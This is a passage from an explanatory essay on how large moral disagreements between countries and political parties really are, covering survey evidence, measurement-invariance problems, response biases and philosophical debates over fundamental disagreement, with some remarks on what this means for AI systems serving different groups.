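Parties also divide over moral questions outside the United States. *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (Poushter and Kent, 2020) describes a Pew survey of 34 countries on whether society should accept homosexuality. In Poland, supporters of Law and Justice, the governing party at the time, were 23 percentage points less likely than other Poles to say it should. In South Korea, the gap between people on the left and right was 39 points. The Polish gap is half the American one in Gallup's poll, but it is between one party's supporters and everybody else, including voters for other conservative parties. The gap between supporters of Law and Justice and those of its main liberal rival would probably be wider.

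Pew Research Center's recent surveys allow a closer comparison between parties and countries, because its 25-country report and its report on the parties use the same American interviews. The table gives the percentage of each party, including people who lean towards it, who call each act wrong. The typical gap between countries is estimated from the between-country shares given earlier.

| Act | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Typical gap between two countries | Widest gap between two countries |
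|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having an abortion | 24% | 71% | 47 | About 35 | 88 |
| Homosexuality | 20% | 59% | 39 | About 39 | 91 |
| Viewing pornography | 39% | 65% | 26 | About 23 | 65 |
| Gambling | 24% | 33% | 9 | About 25 | 62 |
| Married people having an affair | 88% | 93% | 5 | About 14 | 39 |

America's Democrats and Republicans are further apart on abortion than two typical countries are, and about as far apart on homosexuality. They differ slightly more over homosexuality than Americans and Germans do, but less than half as much as Nigerians and Swedes do. On gambling and extramarital affairs, which the parties don't fight over, they differ much less than two typical countries do.

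This comparison is good evidence that party differences can be as large as national ones on a few contested acts, but it can't show that Democrats and Republicans are as different in general as two foreign cultures. People can choose or leave a party because of its position on abortion, whereas few choose a nationality that way. Parties therefore sort people by their views on the issues that politicians argue about. Pew also chose acts that Americans debate and left out ones that nearly everyone condemns, such as murder and stealing.

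### Grouping people by their values

Party looks less important when the questions cover more topics. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) used about 200 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering 81 countries between 1980 and 2020. They asked how well party, religion, ethnicity and gender separate people with different values, and compared each with the best possible division into two groups.

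They first reduced the 200 questions to a smaller number of underlying dimensions, so that several questions about religion, for instance, would not dominate the result. Each person then has a position on these dimensions. The "antagonism" between two people is the squared distance between their positions. An algorithm called *k*-means divides each country's respondents into two groups so that the average antagonism inside the groups is as low as possible. If *E*(*P*) is the average antagonism between two random people in the whole country, and *E*\* is the average inside the two groups, the reduction is

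*r* = (*E*(*P*) − *E*\*) / *E*(*P*)

This reduction equals the share of all variation in values that lies between the groups, so it can be read the same way as a between-country share. The same calculation works for groups defined by party or gender. The table gives averages across countries in the most recent wave.

| How people are grouped | Share of variation in values between the groups |
|---|---|
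| Two groups formed from people's values | 41.5% |
| Religion | 13.4% |
| Political party | 9.0% |
| Ethnicity | 3.4% |
| Gender | 1.3% |

The algorithm finds the best dividing line even where opinion forms a single hump, so the first figure doesn't prove that countries consist of two moral camps. If values lay along one bell curve and were split in the middle, the difference between the two halves would account for 64% of the variation. The figures for party and religion are more informative, because the researchers didn't choose those groups to maximize the result.

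In the United States, differences between the two value groups have accounted for around 40% of the variation in values for four decades, and the main dividing lines, religiosity and social capital, were the same in 2017 as in 1981. Differences between the parties' supporters accounted for less than 5% of the variation before 2000, 10% by the mid-2000s, and about 15% in the last decade of the data. By 2017, the average Republican voter's position coincided with the centre of one of the value groups. Desmet and colleagues conclude that Americans have sorted themselves into parties that match their existing divisions, without becoming more divided in their values.

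Gallup's figures only partly fit this account. Sorting could explain why fewer Republicans now call themselves pro-choice, since pro-choice voters may have left the party. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in Republican acceptance of gay relations, which was about 20 points in four years. Acceptance among all Americans also fell over that period, from 71% to 62%, so some people must have changed their views, or at least the answers they give pollsters.

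If the two parties were equal in size and differed along a single bell-shaped dimension, a 15% share of the variation would put them about 0.84 standard deviations apart. That gap is large, but most of the variation is still within the parties. An AI system that knew only a user's party could infer something about that person's likely view of abortion but rather little about their values as a whole. Religion would be slightly more informative in the average country, and it is also informative on some American issues. Evans and Corichi found that 72% of White evangelical Protestants call homosexuality wrong, compared with 13% of people with no religion, a wider gap than the one between the parties.

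### What each side thinks the other believes

People tend to overestimate the moral differences between the parties. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) studied 2,212 Americans (1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives). Participants filled in the moral foundations questionnaire either with their own answers or as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would, so the researchers could compare the imagined answers with the real ones.

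Participants knew which side cares more about each moral foundation. But liberals, moderates and conservatives all exaggerated the differences, including when they judged their own side. Liberals were the least accurate, and the largest errors were their underestimates of how much conservatives care about harm and fairness.

The word "typical" may account for some of the exaggeration. Someone asked to answer as a typical conservative may picture an activist or a politician, who does hold stronger views than the average conservative. The participants were also volunteers rather than a representative sample, so the size of the error could be different in the general population. Even with these two problems, the stereotype is still an inaccurate guide to ordinary voters.

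*People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear et al., 2024) examined beliefs about acts that almost everyone condemns, such as embezzlement and child pornography, rather than issues on which the parties disagree. In eight studies, including a survey of a representative sample of Americans and an analysis of social media posts, both Democrats and Republicans overestimated how many of their opponents approve of such acts. People who overestimated more also tended to see their opponents as less human. Learning that even one opponent condemned these wrongs made participants more willing to work with people from the other party.

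Some respondents may have given high estimates to express dislike, without believing that many of their opponents approve of child pornography. But the correction had an effect, which suggests that at least some of the belief is sincere. Hostility between the parties has grown, and The Tablet's *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026) notes that rising numbers of Republicans and Democrats call people in the other party immoral. Gallup found that only 8% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans consider affairs acceptable, which doesn't support the idea that either party has abandoned basic rules.

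An AI system could inherit these exaggerations. Language models are trained partly on what liberals write about conservatives' morals and what conservatives write about liberals'. If those writers exaggerate as survey respondents do, a model asked to answer as a typical Republican may reproduce the stereotype. This is an inference, because neither study tested a language model. The bias that Puryear and colleagues found in social media posts makes it more plausible, since developers train models on similar text. But the training text also includes what Republicans and Democrats write about themselves, along with polls like Gallup's, so the error could be small. If it is large, systems built to serve each party would disagree more often than the parties' supporters do.

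## Checking that a question means the same to both groups

The gaps reported so far reflect moral differences only if people who hold the same view give the same answer. If people in one country agree with survey statements more readily than people in another, or understand a key word differently, their scores will differ even if their morals are the same. Measurement invariance is the property that rules this out. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) describes three levels of it, each stricter than the last.

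Suppose a survey measures how strongly people feel a duty to their families, and one of its statements is "Adult children should visit their parents every week". Respondents rate it from 1 to 10. The usual statistical model is

answer = intercept + loading × sense of duty + error

The loading is how much the answer rises with each extra point of duty. The intercept is the answer expected from someone who feels no duty. Suppose duty runs from 0 to 10 and the loading is 0.5 in each of two countries. In the first, most people live near their parents and a weekly visit is easy, so the intercept is 4. In the second, families live far apart and the intercept is 2. A person whose duty is 6 answers 7 in the first country and 5 in the second.

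| Level | What must be the same in every group | How the example could fail | What the level permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which questions go with which concern | In one country, people visit to share farm work, so answers have nothing to do with duty | Saying that the questions reflect the same concern in both groups |
| Same loadings (metric) | How much an answer rises with the concern | The loading is 0.5 in one country and 0.1 in the other, where everyone visits out of habit | Comparing relationships, such as whether religious people feel more duty in both countries |
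| Same intercepts (scalar) | The answer expected from people with equal concern | The intercepts are 4 and 2 | Comparing averages |

Researchers fit the model to each group's answers, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.90 or 0.95. The test needs several questions about each concern, because a single question can't distinguish a higher intercept from a stronger concern. Even at its strictest level, the test can miss a habit of agreeing with everything. If people in one country give higher answers to every question, the model may treat the difference as stronger concern.

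Failing the third level matters less for some purposes than for others. In the example, the two-point gap is misleading about duty but correct about visits, which are what an AI system needs to know about when it advises people on how often to see their parents. Invariance therefore matters most for indexes that combine several questions, such as moral foundations scores, and less for verdicts on particular acts, such as divorce. Translation and answering habits can still distort those verdicts.

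### The moral foundations questionnaire

The original moral foundations questionnaire did badly in a demanding test by Iurino and Saucier (2020). They used answers to a 20-question short form from students in 27 of the 33 countries that Saucier and colleagues had surveyed. Atari and colleagues cite the test in explaining why the questionnaire needed revision.

Iurino and Saucier divided the countries into three sets of nine and tested a model of the theory's five foundations on the first set. The model failed in all nine countries because it estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more categories than the answers support. They then regrouped the questions to fit these nine countries, and only 10 of the 20 grouped mainly with the foundation they were meant to measure. The regrouped model ran in six of the next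 nine countries and two of the last nine. In those six, the CFI was 0.87 with the same structure, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts, so even the regrouped questions did not support comparing national averages.

The short form, the fixed question order and the modest samples (139 to 411 students per country) may all have contributed to the failure. But a questionnaire about general beliefs, given to the same students, failed in only two countries, so the samples can't be the whole explanation.

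Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, reached the opposite conclusion about the five foundations. They also tested the short form, in 30 societies, and found the same five-part structure in WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries, but the loadings differed between the two groups. The two teams therefore disagree only about the first level, whether the structure is the same, and neither result justifies comparing average scores between Western and non-Western countries. The teams may disagree partly because comparing two large blocs gives steadier estimates than fitting a model to a few hundred students in each country, though it can also hide differences among the countries in a bloc.

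The short form can have problems even within one country. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation to 1,496 students. The answers did not fit the five foundations, and the loadings differed between men and women. The full 30-question version has done better. Among 2,282 Swedish adults, most comparisons between groups such as men and women or young and old reached the third level, except those involving people with very little education or income. Comparisons of left and right passed under some versions of the model but not others. The evidence for gaps between political groups in one country is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for gaps between countries, but it is not conclusive.

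The revised questionnaire does better across countries, though by a more lenient standard. Atari and colleagues used the alignment method, which allows some questions to work differently across countries and looks for a solution in which only a few do. By convention, averages are comparable if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ. Almost all the loadings were comparable. The share of intercepts that differed was 5% for care, 11% for proportionality, 17% for authority, 22% for equality, 25% for loyalty (just under the limit) and 40% for purity. The least comparable purity statement describes the body as a temple with something sacred inside.

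Countries appear to differ most on purity, which is also the foundation where the comparison between them is weakest. The gap is too wide to come only from one odd statement, especially as countries also disagree about sex and marriage when surveys ask about particular acts. But its exact size is uncertain. Independent checks of the revised questionnaire have only begun. *Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2* (Frisari, Bonora and colleagues, 2025) found the same structure among Italian men and women, which is only the first level of equivalence. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a published plan to test about 1,200 Germans.

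### Emancipative values

The dispute over Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values is about whether invariance tests are the right standard. The index combines twelve World Values Survey questions in four groups. "Autonomy" covers whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience. "Choice" covers whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. "Equality" covers women's education, jobs and political leadership, and "voice" covers free speech and having a say at work and in government.

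Alemán and Woods (2016) tested this index and its predecessors on surveys from 1981 to 2014. According to Sokolov, they concluded that the scores were mostly comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. Their test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those four had just one country each. Sokolov therefore tested all ten, using data from 2010 to 2014, and the index failed at the first level. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was negative, very weak or indistinguishable from zero. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls that his models would not run when he tried something similar with the older index of self-expression values.

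Choice was the exception and passed Sokolov's approximate test in all the survey's countries. This test lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries. Sokolov describes a common setting, which assumes that 95% of these differences are smaller than about 0.2. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) examined the belief that good and evil are real forces. Exact tests gave only marginal support for comparing averages, but an approximate test supported it.

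Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the premise of invariance tests that a hidden attitude causes all the answers. If it did, people who score high on one question should score high on the others. They say their index instead adds up separate ingredients, much as an index of living standards might add up income, schooling and health, which needn't rise together in every person.

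They also argue that culture exists mainly at the level of societies. Approval of abortion and support for gender equality, for example, can be weakly related among individuals even when their national averages are strongly related. They attribute this partly to random errors in individual answers, which cancel out in an average. Finally, they say the best evidence that an index is valid is its links with things outside it, and emancipative values are closely linked with democracy.

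Sokolov replies that averaging removes only the errors that vary from person to person. If random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, it typically moves the average of 1,000 respondents by about 0.06. But if a translation makes everyone answer one point higher, the average will be one point too high however many people take part. When such an error affects several questions, their national averages will correlate for that reason alone. Sokolov also objects that an index combining different components can predict democracy well without showing which component is responsible.

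Researchers have continued to disagree about how much this problem matters. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) called it overstated. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) responded with two examples in which ignoring the problem substantially distorted the conclusions. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (Zhirkov and Welzel, 2024) disputes the assumption that a failed invariance test shows that the questions mean different things in different countries.

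The critics have the better case against using Welzel and Inglehart's full index to estimate a divergence rate, which depends on how far apart the citizens of two countries are. The index may be useful for predicting which countries are democratic, as Welzel and Inglehart argue, but it can do that without measuring this distance. The critics' objection mostly doesn't apply to the evidence on abortion, divorce and homosexuality, which are some of the acts on which countries differ most.

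### Distortions that inflate or hide disagreement

**Agreeing with everything** can do either. In Atari and colleagues' data, Egypt scores between 1.2 and 1.8 points above Japan on all six foundations, each scored from 1 to 5. If we subtract each country's average across the six, the two differ by at most about a third of a point on any foundation. Across all 19 countries, the same subtraction reduces the standard deviation of the national averages from 0.31 to 0.14 for care and from 0.54 to 0.29 for purity, the foundation that still varies most.

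The subtraction can also reverse a gap. Egyptians score about 0.4 points higher than the Irish on care before the subtraction and about 0.5 points lower after it. Neither figure is clearly right, because the subtraction also removes any real tendency to care more about everything. Questions that force a choice, such as how to divide money between two people, largely avoid the problem.

A tendency to **choose the ends of the scale** mostly distorts differences in how strongly groups hold a view. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that American students chose extreme answers more often than Canadian, Japanese and Taiwanese students. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North American students. These habits were too weak to change the comparisons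 of averages. Even where they are stronger, they move answers towards or away from the midpoint but rarely across it, so they seldom put the majorities of two groups on opposite sides.

**When people rate themselves against their compatriots**, their answers hide disagreement between countries. Someone who respects authority more than most people in a very deferential country may consider themselves only slightly deferential. In *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) noted that experts considered East Asians more collectivistic than North Americans, but standard questionnaires did not show this difference. The expected difference grew when the researchers told participants which group to compare themselves with. The revised moral foundations questionnaire is vulnerable to this problem because it asks how well statements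 describe the respondent. A question about whether divorce is justifiable is less vulnerable because it gives people less reason to compare themselves with their neighbours.

When two groups have opposite norms, people who give the respectable answer instead of their own make the groups seem to disagree more than they do. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated*, gave Americans lists of statements and asked only how many were true of them. Some participants' lists included an extra, sensitive statement, so the researchers could estimate how many people it applied to from the difference in average counts, without learning any individual's answer. Disapproval of having an openly gay manager was about two-thirds higher with this method than when the researchers asked directly.

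If some Swedes hide their disapproval of homosexuality and some Nigerians hide their acceptance, the two countries will look further apart than they are. The same could happen with Democrats and Republicans. But when both groups share a norm, such as the one against bribery, people who would make exceptions may not admit it, and a survey can miss a real difference in how many there are in each group.

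**Translation and survey method** can make any two countries look more or less alike than they are, but across many countries these errors tend to increase the spread between national averages. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* compared health professionals in California, France and China and found only the first level of invariance. Its possible explanations include that respondents understood the wording differently and that France and China used paper forms while California did not. Giving everyone the same text doesn't solve the problem. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people were more willing to push the man in the Footbridge dilemma when they read it in a foreign language. A survey in English could therefore make bilingual students in India or Kenya seem more willing to sacrifice one person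 than they would be in their first language.

**Student and online samples** tend to hide differences between countries and, if they attract political enthusiasts, to exaggerate differences between parties. But Saucier and colleagues point out that well-educated respondents may vary less in how readily they agree with statements. This may make students' answers easier to compare, which would partly make up for their being less representative.

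**Choosing questions because they show differences** makes groups seem to disagree more than they do, and no invariance test can detect this. Psychologists often pick topics on which they expect cultures to differ, and journals publish differences more readily than similarities. Pollsters ask about abortion every year but rarely ask whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour. Test designers also tend to drop questions that everyone answers the same way, because those questions can't show how one person differs from another. Even Saucier and colleagues' broad survey, with 281 questions from 17 sources, starts from questionnaires designed to tell people apart. The percentage of survey questions on which two groups disagree is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would disagree about everyday decisions.

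### Stated morals and lost wallets

Groups can agree in surveys and still behave very differently. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street and asked the employee to deal with it. The transparent wallets held business cards with the supposed owner's email address, and some also held about $13 in local currency. The researchers recorded whether the employee emailed the owner.

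Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. National rates varied from about 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland, a much wider range than one would expect from surveys, in which nearly everyone condemns theft. Even so, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues found in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* that reporting rates correlated strongly with survey answers about trust in strangers and about whether moral rules extend beyond one's own circle.

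Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the lost-wallet experiment in China and also checked whether employees had kept the wallets safe for the owner to collect. Many had done so without sending an email. An email is a good sign of honesty only where people consider it the normal way to return a wallet, so counting emails made Chinese employees look less honest than they were.

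Even a perfect measure of people's behaviour would not settle what an AI system faithful to their ethics should do. An employee may be too busy to email the owner of a lost wallet, yet believe that they ought to. The system should then send the email. But if the employee thinks that keeping the wallet safe is enough, the system should respect that view. The wallet experiment can't distinguish these cases, so its wide range of results doesn't imply an equally wide range of moral judgments.

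### A checklist for a claimed moral gap

- Is the gap about a particular act or about an index? The averages on an index are comparable only if the intercepts are at least approximately equal.
- Does the gap survive a correction for agreeing with everything, or appear when people have to choose? Egypt's lead over Japan on care does not survive the correction.
- Did people rate themselves or judge an act? Self-ratings may hide a gap between countries.
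- Did both groups answer in a language they know well, by the same method, and with similar pressure to give a respectable answer?
- Whom did the researchers recruit? Students may understate a gap between countries, and political enthusiasts may overstate one between parties.
- Why did the researchers choose these questions? A gap on a famous controversy says little about ordinary decisions.
- Do the majorities favour opposite options? Habits of using the scale are a likelier explanation for a difference of degree than for a wide difference of direction.

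## Telling differences in basic values from differences in belief

A moral disagreement is *fundamental* if it would remain after both sides accepted the same non-moral facts, reasoned without error and had no personal stake in the answer. Philosophers call roughly this "radical" disagreement. The gaps reported so far may or may not be fundamental, because the people compared may also differ in their factual beliefs, reasoning or personal stakes. The difference matters for AI because a system may know more than the people it serves. If two populations disagree only because one has its facts wrong, a faithful system serving each could choose the same act, provided both systems have the facts right.

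Suppose people accept smacking a child for running into the road if they think the benefit outweighs the pain. Let *p* be the probability they give to the smack stopping the child from doing it again, and let *w* be how much they care about that result relative to the child's pain. They accept the smack when *w* × *p* is greater than 1.

| Community | *w* | *p* | *w* × *p* | Verdict now | Verdict if convinced that *p* is 0.6 |
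|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Accept | Accept |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Reject | Accept |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Reject | Reject |

Communities A and B have the same values but reach opposite verdicts because they hold different beliefs about what smacking does. A and C share the same belief but disagree because their basic values differ. Researchers who ask only whether smacking is justifiable can't distinguish B from C, since both say no. They also can't see that this agreement depends on B's current belief about what smacking does. If B came to believe that smacking works 60% of the time, B would accept it and C would still reject it, so new information can start a disagreement as well as end one.

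### Brandt among the Hopi

The philosopher Richard Brandt faced this problem in the 1950s. Anthropologists had described moral codes very unlike Western ones, but they often recorded too little about people's religious and factual beliefs to show where the differences came from. So Brandt spent time among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and interviewed them himself. In his best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

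Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this. His informants did not think that animals feel no pain, and they did not expect an afterlife in which animals receive a reward for their suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

His method was sensible, but he could rule out only the beliefs he thought of. Perhaps the Hopi believed, for example, that rough play with animals made children hardier. People can also tolerate a practice without thinking it right. Many white American parents of the time probably let their sons shoot at sparrows, but might still have called it cruel if asked.

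Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, objects more generally that acts, words and institutions take their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider can't be certain that both sides are judging the same thing. She thinks anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures may be unable to overcome this difficulty. Brandt's report gives her some support. He put quotation marks around "pets" and "played", presumably because neither word quite fitted. An American who condemns cruelty to a pet may be condemning the betrayal of an animal in someone's care, and the Hopi may not have seen the birds as animals in their care.

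The encyclopedia entry, co-written by John Doris, a party to this dispute, offers two replies. The first is that if fieldwork can't establish disagreement, it can't establish agreement either. That is true, but it doesn't help show that a fundamental disagreement exists. The second reply, that careful observation and interviews can overcome the problem, is more persuasive. An interviewer can ask what a child owes to a captured bird, and the answer would remove some of the doubt. Moody-Adams has given a good reason to treat Brandt's conclusion as uncertain, but not to give up on fieldwork.

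Donald Davidson argued that extensive moral disagreement is impossible in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* illustrates his argument with trees. If another society seemed to have mostly false beliefs about trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated its word for "tree", and Davidson thought the same applied to moral words. One reply is that moral words may work more like "amusing", since nobody suspects a mistranslation when foreigners laugh at different jokes. The disagreements in surveys are also much narrower than the ones he ruled out. Swedes and Indonesians disagree about abortion, but large majorities in both countries condemn affairs, so they probably mean something similar by "unacceptable".

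### The argument from honour cultures

Doris and Alexandra Plakias chose a more familiar case, in which both sides share a language and much else. They argued against philosophers who believe in objective moral truths and expect people to agree about them once everyone is informed, rational and impartial. Such philosophers have to explain away current moral disagreements, and Doris and Plakias argued that none of the standard explanations works for some of these.

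Their main example is research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white men in the American South, who live in what anthropologists call a culture of honour, where a man must answer an insult or look weak. Nisbett and Cohen found that white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.

Researchers sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictional job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

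In a laboratory experiment, an actor bumped into male students and swore at them. The insult roughly doubled the rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, among southerners but made little difference among northerners. Testosterone also rose much more among southerners.

Doris and Plakias then went through the possible explanations. Self-interest seemed unlikely, because southerners appeared willing to apply the code to everyone. One employer told the applicant that anybody could have ended up in his situation. Nobody had shown that southerners reason worse than northerners. Both groups would also agree on the facts, for example, that the man in the bar had insulted the applicant.

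The evidence that the two groups disagree about what is right is too weak for this argument. Fraser and Hauser reply that northerners and southerners may differ only in degree, in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult. An employer can write a kind letter to a man while believing that he did wrong, and a rise in testosterone is not a moral judgment. The survey is better evidence, but one group can choose "extremely justified" more often than the other without most of its members approving. Doris and his co-authors say they are unconvinced by this criticism, but the results they describe don't refute it.

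Southerners and northerners may also differ in factual belief, less about whether the remark was an insult than about what happens to a man who ignores one. Nisbett and Cohen trace southern honour to herders from remote parts of Britain, whose animals were easy to steal and who couldn't rely on the state to punish thieves. A reputation for hitting back protected their livelihood. A southerner who still believes that an unanswered insult invites worse treatment could share all of a northerner's values. If that belief is out of date, better information could correct it.

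Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, gives another reason for doubt. People absorb many norms without thinking about them and judge mostly by quick intuition, so neither northerners nor southerners have done the reflection that realists have in mind. Reflective equilibrium is a method of repeatedly adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. If both sides did this, their disagreement might disappear, but people who start from different intuitions could also reach different, equally coherent views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, descriptions of the method are too vague to show whether anyone has applied it competently.

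Doris and Plakias's second example is less famous and more convincing. In an unpublished experiment, Chinese and American undergraduates read about a town where the authorities frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a riot that will kill many people unless someone is punished. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The researchers also asked about beliefs, including whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant differences between the groups.

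They might still have missed a relevant belief. For example, a student who expects the truth to come out and cause an even worse riot has a factual reason to oppose the plan. Fitzpatrick argues instead that both groups seem to value individual liberty and public peace and disagree only about how to trade them off, which he thinks is arguably less of a problem for moral realism. The disagreement would still be fundamental as defined here, because the groups could agree on every fact and weigh the two goods differently, as communities A and C do. The dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) also rejects the idea that shared values are enough to make such cases harmless to realism. The authorities must either frame the man or not, so two AI systems that each followed one group's weighting would give them opposite advice.

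### Experiments that ask about harm or change the facts

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to remove factual disagreement by using stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody. They interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. The stories included a family that ate its dog after a car killed it and a woman who cleaned her toilet with her country's flag.

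Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as breaches of convention or as private choices. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, called them morally wrong. Social class made more difference than nationality, so well-off Brazilians were closer to well-off Americans than to poorer Brazilians. Similarly, in the World Values Survey, educated people in many countries are closer to the West in their values.

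The interviewers also asked whether each act had harmed anyone. When the researchers left out the people who saw a victim, the differences between groups grew. They should have shrunk if everyone judges by perceived harm. This is some of the best evidence that groups can disagree about an act while agreeing that nobody got hurt. It isn't conclusive, because someone may answer "no" and still think that eating a pet weakens a family's affection for animals.

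Cecilia Wainryb took the opposite approach in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She asked young people to judge acts such as a parent spanking a child, then to judge them again under the opposite assumption about the facts. Many changed their verdicts, and those who did resembled community B, whose rejection of smacking depends on a belief that it seldom works.

Haidt and Wainryb don't contradict each other, because they studied different acts. People can easily imagine that spanking works or that it doesn't, but it is harder to name a fact that would change someone's mind about the flag. Both kinds of disagreement clearly exist, but neither experiment shows how common each one is, because both research teams chose their stories to make a point.

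### Intentions in ten societies

Many psychologists had assumed that people everywhere blame accidental harm less than deliberate harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two Western ones. In some of the stories used, a man stole a bag, poisoned a well, hit someone or ate forbidden food, either on purpose or by accident. In others, he always punched another man, but his reason varied. He might be defending himself, trying to reach a dangerous fire, or mistakenly thinking the other man was attacking his son.

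People in Los Angeles almost completely excused a man who had made a reasonable mistake, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some places, people judged a man who put insecticide in the water supply, believing it was safe, as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as one who knew it was poison. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the way people in large industrial societies judge may be a fairly recent cultural norm.

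None of the ten societies ignored intentions altogether. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that all of them excused some harms because of the person's reasons, including self-defence and necessity. Western countries also disregard intentions in some cases. In American law, the owner of a wild animal is liable for any injury it causes, and ordinary Americans ignore intentions when they judge someone who broke a speed limit.

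Barrett and Saxe also argue from the statistics that context matters more than culture. How much intentions counted varied about as much between the four situations as between the ten societies, which supports their argument. They add that the interaction between situation and society explained about twice as much variation as either of those differences. But that interaction is itself a cultural difference, because it means that one society considers theft worse than another does, relative to the other acts, whatever the thief intended. The interaction therefore weakens the claim that each society gives intentions a fixed weight, but it doesn't show that societies agree.

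Their better argument is that some of the differences may come from circumstances or beliefs. Where water is scarce, people may think that putting anything in a well is so dangerous that no mistake is excusable. People in a wet country might agree if they lived there. Something similar seems to happen in Madagascar, where many people believe that incest causes failed crops and the deaths of children whether or not the couple knew they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there nevertheless understood the role of intention well. Adults who disregarded it when judging incest clearly distinguished killing a neighbour's chicken by accident from killing it on purpose.

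The punch is harder to explain this way, since its danger doesn't depend on the water supply. People may disagree about how carefully a father should look before he hits someone, but that is at least partly a moral question. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* makes the fair point that people everywhere could take intentions into account and still show it differently from place to place. An AI system helping to settle a dispute over the punch would still have to decide how much the mistake excuses.

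Evidence from historical records is less reliable here. Curtin and colleagues found that 16 of the 38 societies with enough information had rules that punish or demand compensation for some harms, mostly killings, regardless of intent. Barrett and Saxe reply that these rules often exist to compensate the victim's family, and that most of the societies also distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. A family may demand payment for an accidental death without thinking the killer is a bad person, so rules about compensation are a poor guide to moral judgments about the person who caused the harm.

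In the Mexican state of Chiapas, Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayans did not judge causing harm by acting to be worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Urban Mayans living nearby did, and so did Western internet users. Fraser and Hauser consider this a more persuasive case of moral disagreement than southern honour, and Doris and his co-authors also find it compelling. Because the harms were identical, a hidden difference in belief is less likely to explain the disagreement. But the contrast between rural and urban Mayans suggests that the view may depend on how people live. In a small village where everyone has a duty to help, standing by may break a rule that doesn't exist in a city.

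### Rules that most societies share

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues began with similarities instead. They think morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and derive seven rules from this idea: help your family, be loyal to your group, return favours, be brave, respect superiors, divide things fairly and respect property. In 2019, they published a test of the theory against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, a paper that reviews the theory, the descriptions almost always mentioned the predicted behaviours and always presented them as good.

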